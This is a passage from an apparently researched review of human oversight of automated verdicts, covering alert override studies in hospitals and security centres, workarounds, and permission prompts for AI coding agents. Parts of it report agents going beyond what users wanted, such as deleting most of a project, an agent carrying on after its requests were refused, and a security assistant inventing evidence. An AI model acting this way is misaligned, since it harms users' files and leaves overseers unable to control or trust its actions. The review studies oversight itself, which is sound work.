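*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when it offers alternatives. It extended the work on fact-checking to reasoning, long documents and detecting deception. On questions where the AI had little confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where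 the AI was wrong could be due to chance.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) came closer to guardrail review in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Others worked through smaller questions, most of which the AI had already answered. The researchers combined three people's judgements on each item.

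| | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with candidate answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | 89.7% → 81.2% |
| No help, compared with smaller questions | 36.2% → 21.8% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Showing candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy, because people did better where the AI was right. But they missed 19% of unsafe plans with candidate answers, compared with 10% without them. On one set of items about deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

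Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the decline. Both AI assistants worked without web search, so neither kind of help gave people independent evidence. On one set of factual questions, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. A guardrail that lists three possible policy violations could have the same weakness if all three come from the same misreading of a message.

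### Making people think first

An interface can also force people to make an effort before they accept a verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they had to click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. The table covers the first part of the decision, picking the ingredient.

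| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of correct answers on photographs the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on those photographs than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain.

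Participants found the forced designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more and liked the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, forced thinking significantly improved the complete decision, including the substitute, for people who enjoy mental effort, but not for those who don't.

A 30-second wait before each of 500 verdicts would add more than four hours to a reviewer's day. Having reviewers decide before they see the verdict also takes time, but it records the unaided judgement needed to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' reliance measures.

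### How the single studies fit the average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answer or showed its confidence made no significant difference.

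The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment in the review, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

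Jain and colleagues' success fits this pattern because they first found the sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI, then gave people evidence. An operator who wants reviewers to correct a guardrail could test which kinds of verdict reviewers judge better than the guardrail does, and send them those.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI only. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers made small checks. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

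In the update, unlike in the earlier review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This result is exploratory and doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. The AI was usually more accurate than people in the decision tasks the update covers, so explanations could have produced the gain just by persuading people to follow the AI.

### When the reviewer is on record

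An audit trail often records who made each decision, and this can change how people behave. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

Motivating people with higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI in one experiment but not in another. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when a correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Jain and colleagues offered to double workers' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among people who worked alone, accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on it as before. People who try harder can reliably spot a maze path that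 crosses a wall, but extra effort may help them less when the AI gives a plausible argument.

Being on record can also make people defensive, because others judge the decision after learning how it turned out. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to follow flags that seem wrong, and patients may then have unnecessary tests. The experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it doesn't show how often radiologists do this.

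The design of a guardrail's log could create a similar incentive. Solozobov's format requires a reason and a pseudonym when someone overrides a decision. If a log asks for neither when the reviewer agrees, then agreeing takes less work and leaves less to criticise. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected blame will override only if

probability that the filter is wrong > blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong acceptance)

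If wrongly overriding the filter and wrongly agreeing with it attract equal blame, the threshold for overriding is 50%. If a wrong override attracts four times as much blame, the threshold is 80%. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the ten digits are a complaint number would then leave the mask on, and the log would record agreement with the filter. The bias can also favor overriding, which is safer for the reviewer where customers complain loudly about false blocks and nobody traces leaks back to a reviewer.

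An operator can reduce this bias by checking random samples of both acceptances and overrides and asking for reasons for both. It also helps to record how often the filter was wrong on similar items at the time. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, jurors who learned how often the AI raised false alarms tended to blame the radiologist less for disagreeing with it. A reviewer at the bank could cite a similar figure if an override later proved wrong.

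## Logs of deployed systems: how often people override or wave through

Experimenters can plant mistakes and measure how often people catch them. The log of a working system covers far more decisions, made by people doing their own jobs, but it usually records only what they did. Someone has to review individual cases to find out whether they were right. Researchers have done this most often in hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions.

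### Medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against rules about allergies, drug interactions, doses, kidney function and age. If a rule matches, a warning appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Doctors usually know more about the case they are deciding than guardrail reviewers do, because they wrote the order and have seen the patient.

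*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered more kinds of alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

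In some settings, physicians override only a minority of alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 alerts in Saudi Arabia, where physicians accepted 78% in emergency care, 74% on the wards and 71% in outpatient clinics.

None of these rates shows whether the doctors were right, so some researchers had pharmacists or physicians read patients' records and judge a sample of overrides against criteria agreed beforehand. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) did this for allergy warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports such a review for drug interactions in primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports one for drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji,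 Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers several kinds of alert over three years at a 793-bed hospital.

| Alerts | Number and period | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Over 150,000, 2009–2011 | 81% in hospital, 77% outpatient | Over 96% | Pharmacists |
| Interactions, primary care | 24,849, 2009–2011 | 60% | 68% of 496 | Pharmacists |
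| Kidney function, outpatients | 4,120, 2009–2011 | 78% | 29% of 289 | Physicians |
| Several kinds, in hospital | Three years | 73% | About 60% | Physicians and pharmacists |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. But if the samples are typical, they wrongly overrode about 3% of all allergy alerts and about 55% of all kidney alerts. An auditor who saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

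A hospital-wide average can hide the same contrast. In Nanji and colleagues' study, reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2.2% of overrides of suggestions to switch drugs because of the patient's kidneys. Nanji and Slight worked together on some of this research and may have analysed some of the same alerts, so their similar results on allergies don't independently confirm each other.

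A low override rate can also be misleading. Poly and colleagues' review includes an intensive-care study from 2016–2017 in which doctors overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older people. Reviewers judged 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. The doctors also overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate.

In intensive care at the same hospital in 2009–2011, doctors overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved of only 27% of those overrides. Between the two periods, the hospital replaced its own carefully tailored rules with a commercial set, which produced many kidney alerts of little clinical value. Worse alerts are the more likely explanation for the rise in the override rate from 74% to 97%, but an operator who saw only that rise might have blamed the doctors.

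### Whether a high override rate means fatigue

People often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues reason that if tired doctors were dismissing everything, they would override all kinds of alert at similarly high rates. The intensive-care doctors' override rates ranged from 2.3% to 97.1% across kinds of alert, so they were distinguishing between them, even if sometimes badly. If doctors instead override alerts because they underestimate one kind of danger, explaining that danger more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove alerts that matter. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue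 as a large, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to keep judging whether the responses in sampled cases were appropriate.

In the study of kidney alerts, the 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. This difference could reflect fatigue, but frequent prescribers may also have had more patients for whom the alerts were irrelevant, and the log can't separate these explanations.

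Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for injuries from medication, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. The patients whose alerts doctors inappropriately override may be sicker to begin with, so the overrides may not cause all of the extra harm.

### Ninety-two per cent right, and half the relevant alerts missed

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed both medication alerts and doctors' responses to them in a Seoul emergency department. The department's software issued 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders between August 2019 and June 2020. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 alerts from 20 frequently overridden types against the patients' records.

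| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately | Reviewers couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, but overriding every alert without reading it would have been right about 91% to 93% of the time, depending on how the six undecided cases are counted. Doctors made the wrong decision on 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered, which the high overall accuracy obscures, as in the earlier base-rate example.

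With only 28 relevant alerts, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded appropriately. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 for judgements of overrides in Poly and colleagues' review. Such scores tend to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here. The Seoul system didn't prompt doctors for a reason, so reviewers had to infer one from the patient's record.

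When systems do ask for a reason, the answers may not help much. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into fatigue. A doctor can choose that option after careful thought or because it is the quickest way to close the window.

### Security alerts

Security teams face a more extreme imbalance. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on software that filters and ranks alerts for analysts. It cites a measurement from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who opened 100 random alerts a day would see one linked to a true attack about every 100 days.

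This figure describes the alerts, not the analysts' decisions, so it isn't comparable with a hospital's override rate. It also leaves out undiscovered attacks. Other large operations may have quite different rates, but the survey's figure at least comes from recorded data, while many widely quoted numbers on alert volume come from industry reports.

Analysts leave many alerts without any decision. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" for this:

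uninvestigated rate = alerts on which no analyst recorded a decision ÷ all alerts

An operator needs to know the share of alerts nobody opened as well as the override rate. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day and analysts open 500, of which they dismiss 450. The dismissal rate is 90%, but it covers only 5% of the alerts. If the team then suppresses a whole class of alerts, the dismissal rate may fall because analysts no longer see that class, but they will also miss any real attack of that kind. The survey lists blanket suppression and skimming by severity among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts.

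Evidence that analysts' judgement declines during a shift is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues include this decline in their definition of alert fatigue, but the main academic study they cite for it reports analysts' perceptions rather than measured accuracy. Few of the 87 core studies in the survey tested anything in a working security centre.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early article on the agent's automatic reviewer, reports an approval rate of 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97%. Neither article gives the number of prompts behind its figure or the period it covers, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

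Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

Within the same product, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to take a single action, so they evidently do reject some of what the agent proposes. But a plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and users may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, so we can't infer from the gap how many dangerous commands people miss.

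The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission checks. Someone who approves 97% of prompts may therefore be one of the more cautious users.

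Anthropic also tried to measure how much harm got through. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. A second score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead of the user.

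The second score is useful because it separates an agent's overreach from a user's own decision to delete a database. But these were flagged sessions rather than a random sample, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. People also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the result is compatible with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish it.

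### What 290 reports of damaged and leaked files add

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

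Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218, and these groups also overlap.

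The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A user could read such a prompt attentively and still approve something harmful, so a log entry of "user approved" doesn't show whether the user was inattentive or lacked information.

Users sometimes turned to automatic approval because restrictions got in their way. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some products run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach, and ask the user for permission to rerun a command outside it when the command fails. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like these push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

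The risk of automatic approval can't be estimated from the 80 reports. They make up 28% of the collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that skip permission checks, but this similarity is not evidence that skipping the checks adds almost no risk. The reports cover many products over two years, include weaknesses that had harmed nobody, and come from people who chose to publish them. Users who feel foolish about approving everything may be less likely to report the result.

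Such a collection also contains few cases of unnoticed harm, because users can't report harm they don't know they approved. Where the reports showed whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users had noticed it immediately and 8% never had. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

### Verdicts that people can hardly reject

A log may show near-total acceptance because the system leaves people little choice. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose alerts had three levels of enforcement.

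| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the alerts' content may explain part of this pattern. Even so, a 97% success rate for mandatory alerts is poor evidence that doctors agreed with them, because most doctors would also appear to comply with a mandatory alert that was wrong.

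Between 2014 and 2019, clerks at Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and an algorithm assigned the person to one of three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

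A clerk who disagreed with the score might therefore leave it in place, and the log would record the case as if the clerk had agreed. Applicants couldn't easily correct the score either, because they didn't know how the scoring worked. To interpret a low override rate, an auditor would need to know what a clerk had to do to change a score, and ideally how often clerks tried and gave up.

### Overrides and dangers missing from the log

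The Seoul hospital's log also missed overrides among the alerts that doctors seemed to have accepted. Park and colleagues selected 182 alerts after which, according to the log, the doctor had dropped the order. They found in the patients' records that in 155 of these cases the doctor had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting these as overrides raised the total from 200 to 355 of the 382 alerts.

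Some of those doctors may have reconsidered and decided the drug was necessary. Even so, an operator who counted each dropped order as a success would have been wrong about 85% of the time in this sample. A guardrail's log would be misleading in the same way if a user rephrased a blocked request and got it through, unless someone linked the two entries.

Dangerous actions that everyone approved are harder to find afterwards. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. They came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The collection couldn't include harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed later, so the test may leave out the cases that are hardest for people to spot.

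Planting a known danger in otherwise ordinary work avoids this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, well below the 20% floor in Turan's simulation. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, so people protecting their own files would probably catch more. The catch rate couldn't have been estimated from the 97% approval rate.

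## Field studies of workarounds and shadow rules

Planting a dangerous command can show how often people miss it, but not why they stopped looking or what they do instead. Workarounds are also hard to spot in a log, so researchers have had to find them by interviewing people and watching them work.

### From a blocked document to a team habit

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. Of these employees, 108 said they took active steps to protect the information they handled. But 53 said security measures had blocked their work, and 43 had responded with practices outside the official rules.

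One employee complained that the company's security blocked documents they needed from outside. Another said "the first trick that was taught to me" by colleagues was to have the sender change the file's extension so that it looked like a different type of file.

This trick probably began as one person's way around a false block. Once colleagues teach it to newcomers, it becomes a shared habit, and people may use it without ever having run into that block.

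Managers helped turn such habits into local rules. In the interviews, 57 people said they worked out what security required by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that managers accepted unofficial practices because they too cared more about getting the work done. One participant described the result as "not policy, my own best practice". Rules varied between teams, although the written policy stayed the same.

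Some workarounds also corrupt the audit trail. Thirteen participants mentioned employees using other people's accounts because getting their own access took too long. In one case, a new team member got access about four months after joining, shortly before leaving. Until then, any log of that person's work would have shown the wrong employee's name.

An official channel for exceptions might have prevented some of this, but eight participants said the security problems they reported seemed to go unnoticed. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend studying workarounds to find where a policy doesn't fit the work, but not simply adopting them, because employees can misjudge the risk. One participant copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which doesn't protect the files if someone steals the stick before then.

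The participants volunteered after an invitation in the company newsletter, and the interviewers didn't directly ask them whether they had broken rules. The figures therefore show how many participants mentioned a practice, not how many employees used it.

### Barcodes on the doorframe

Hospitals use a check that resembles a guardrail more closely. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and software warns if either doesn't match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined this check at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, attended meetings and reviewed a month of override records. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause, including torn labels, failing batteries and chewed wristbands.

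Some false blocks came from a mismatch between the software and the pharmacy. If a doctor ordered 40 mg and the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, the scanner might accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. The nurse had the right dose but had to override the system to record it.

Other nurses avoided scanning the wristband by sticking copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts or scanners, or by wearing several on a sleeve. A nurse can scan a copy without waking the patient, but the scan no longer proves that the nurse is beside the right patient. If the nurse scans one patient's copy and gives the drug to another patient, the system still records a correct match.

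Koppel and colleagues learned from observations, interviews and meetings that nurses were scanning copied barcodes. The override records covered only the cases where nurses openly overrode the system, about 10% of medications, because successfully scanning a copy produces no override. An auditor who tried to reduce overrides could make the problem worse by giving nurses a reason to use copies instead.

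*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites a definition of workarounds as "informal temporary practices" for handling exceptions. But a workaround such as a barcode on a doorframe can persist, because the next shift can use it too.

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could cause but didn't measure how often they occurred. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a later Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients. They saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations.

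Some departures from procedure end in harm or near misses. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) describes reports of medication errors that involved workarounds or overridden alerts. It also cites studies in which barcode systems cut errors by 65% to 86%, which suggests that a check can be worth having even if people often bypass it.

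### Permission prompts that became familiar

Software practitioners described a similar drift in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026. The researchers interviewed 18 people who used AI agents at work, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

One interviewee worried about permission requests at first but said that after many similar ones, "I stopped caring". A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some code described generating it, testing whether it worked and shipping it without reading it.

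About 77% of people said they looked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. This amounts to a private rule of reading only the prompts that look dangerous, which fails when a harmful command looks routine.

Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions to predict future ones, which could make a habit of approving requests permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure instead of a real preference. A system that learned from approvals rushed before a deadline would be just as lenient afterwards, though the user never chose that.

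More information didn't always make oversight easier. 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record such as an audit log, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following everything would turn a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The researchers recommend making important actions, such as opening files, easier to find instead of just displaying more text.

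A refusal can also be hard to interpret afterwards. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but continued the task. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether that alternative respected the limits they had tried to set. A log that listed each refusal separately wouldn't settle this, because the reader would also need to know whether the user had rejected one command or the whole approach.

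The survey's figures on attention are self-reported. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas few of the testers in Anthropic's coding study rejected the planted command. This gap suggests that an operator shouldn't use a survey to estimate how many dangerous requests people would catch. It doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the two groups did different things under different conditions.

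### An AI companion in a security centre

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) could compare what people said with what they did, because two doctoral students spent 14 months working as analysts in a large university's security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts about possible attacks. The students built an AI "companion" that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. The companion can look things up but can't change anything, and an analyst has to decide on the verdict and sign the final report.

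Other analysts could use the companion during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the alerts.

At first, the companion described its lookup results in words, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, analysts used the companion on only three alerts. In the last four weeks of the period, they used it on 48% of all the centre's alerts.

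The screenshots let analysts quickly confirm that a result came from the original source, because the language model could invent text but couldn't produce images. Analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports, so the new drafts also saved them work. Growing familiarity and a later change to the report's layout may also have contributed. Three alerts are too few for a proper comparison.

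Analysts kept the companion's evidence more often than its conclusions.

| Part of the draft | Alerts on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommended action, including "no action" | 74 (69%) |

Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which can hide an attacker but which students also set up for their own projects. The analysts knew such tunnels were ordinary at this university, but no database available to the companion contained that fact.

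An attacker using the same kind of tunnel could benefit from this shadow rule. On 26 of the 108 alerts, analysts also deleted the companion's expressions of doubt before filing their reports, so a later reader would need the original draft to see that the evidence had been ambiguous.

Analysts lost trust in the companion when it made things up or misread the evidence. In one draft, it named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from. In another, it treated malware mentioned in an alert's background documentation as if it had been found on the computer under investigation. The final report also shared much less text with the companion's draft when the companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts.

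Analysts could write their own instructions for the companion, including the order of an investigation and the layout of the report. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98% with personal instructions and 70% with the original ones. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust a system more when they can shape it. But analysts who wrote instructions may have been keener to begin with, and a draft in someone's preferred layout needs less editing.

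Personal instructions also help auditors because they put an analyst's routine into words, and the system keeps each version with the investigation that used it. An instruction to close every tunnel alert would still be unofficial, but someone could find and challenge it.

Nobody independently checked whether the analysts had closed the alerts correctly. An analyst whose final report closely matches the draft may have verified everything or simply copied it. The researchers take the corrections as evidence that analysts remained vigilant, but it's impossible to tell from the mistakes analysts caught how many they missed. Analysts also removed the recommended action from 34 reports and never added one the companion hadn't proposed. This may be right for a queue of mostly harmless alerts, but their changes to recommendations provide no evidence that they would catch a threat the companion had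 dismissed.

### Which alarms analysts respect

The university's tunnel alerts were "benign triggers", a term used in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) for alerts where the rule matches exactly what it should but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of how many alarms were false, but other interviewees attributed most false alarms to benign triggers.

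One customer, for example, sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers can use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts felt they couldn't turn the rule off. They needed an exception for this customer's product, and if nobody wrote it down, a new analyst would have to rediscover it.

If a log records each of these dismissals as a "false positive", the operator can't tell whether the rule is badly written or is a good rule that needs a local exception. The operator would need to improve a badly written rule, but could keep a good one and add a narrow exemption with an owner and perhaps an expiry date.

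Analysts had little respect for commercial tools with secret logic and one-sentence descriptions. They thought better of alarms they had designed themselves, which often combined evidence from several sources. They may have preferred their own alarms because they could fit the rules to their network, as well as because they could read them.

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) explored this preference in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, for which they interviewed 18 security practitioners. Thirteen described problems using machine-learning tools, particularly understanding their results. An analyst can trace a rule's alarm to the clause that matched and add an exception the same day, while correcting a model may require new examples and retraining.

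A rule that is clear to its author may confuse everyone else. One manager said that when an alarm was unclear, people immediately asked "Who wrote the signature?" and went to find that person. A log that named the rule but not its author or purpose would have omitted the information these analysts needed. Interviewees also valued machine learning for finding patterns too complex to write as rules, and ten used rules and machine learning together.

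Interviewees said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more forgiving of missed attacks, which they expected other tools to catch. This makes sense if the other tools do catch them. Otherwise, people may prefer a filter that raises few alarms to one that protects them better, because only false alarms interrupt their work.

One engineer in Mink and colleagues' study wanted the software to show how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This would share useful local knowledge, but it could also spread a bad habit through the whole team and make it look well founded because so many colleagues shared it.

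### Reasons that people can't give

Analysts may follow a good rule without being able to state it. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alarms from their own security centre. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification.

The sample is small, but the result matters for any log that requires a reason for each override. A reviewer may decide on other grounds and then enter a plausible explanation. If an operator turned that explanation into a written rule, the rule could reproduce the wrong part of the reviewer's expertise. Interviewers have the same problem when they ask people why they bypass a filter. They can reduce it by also watching them work, as Banstola and colleagues and Koppel and colleagues did.

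Interviews are also a poor way to find out how common a problem is. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Yet Alahmadi and colleagues report that the practitioners interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't consider false positives a significant issue. The two groups may have meant different things by the term, since an analyst can regard a benign trigger as either a false alarm or a tool doing its job.

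Counting workarounds requires records of the alerts themselves, such as the 115 million that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected from one security centre over four years for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. To learn whether a workaround causes harm, researchers would also have to compare outcomes with and without it.

### Meta's list of exceptions

An organisation can build exceptions into its system without including them in its public rules. Meta did this with cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities, business partners and other selected users extra review before removal.

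The programme addressed a real problem. In a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, noted that Meta tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Wrongly removing a post by a president or a newspaper could also do more damage than most mistakes.

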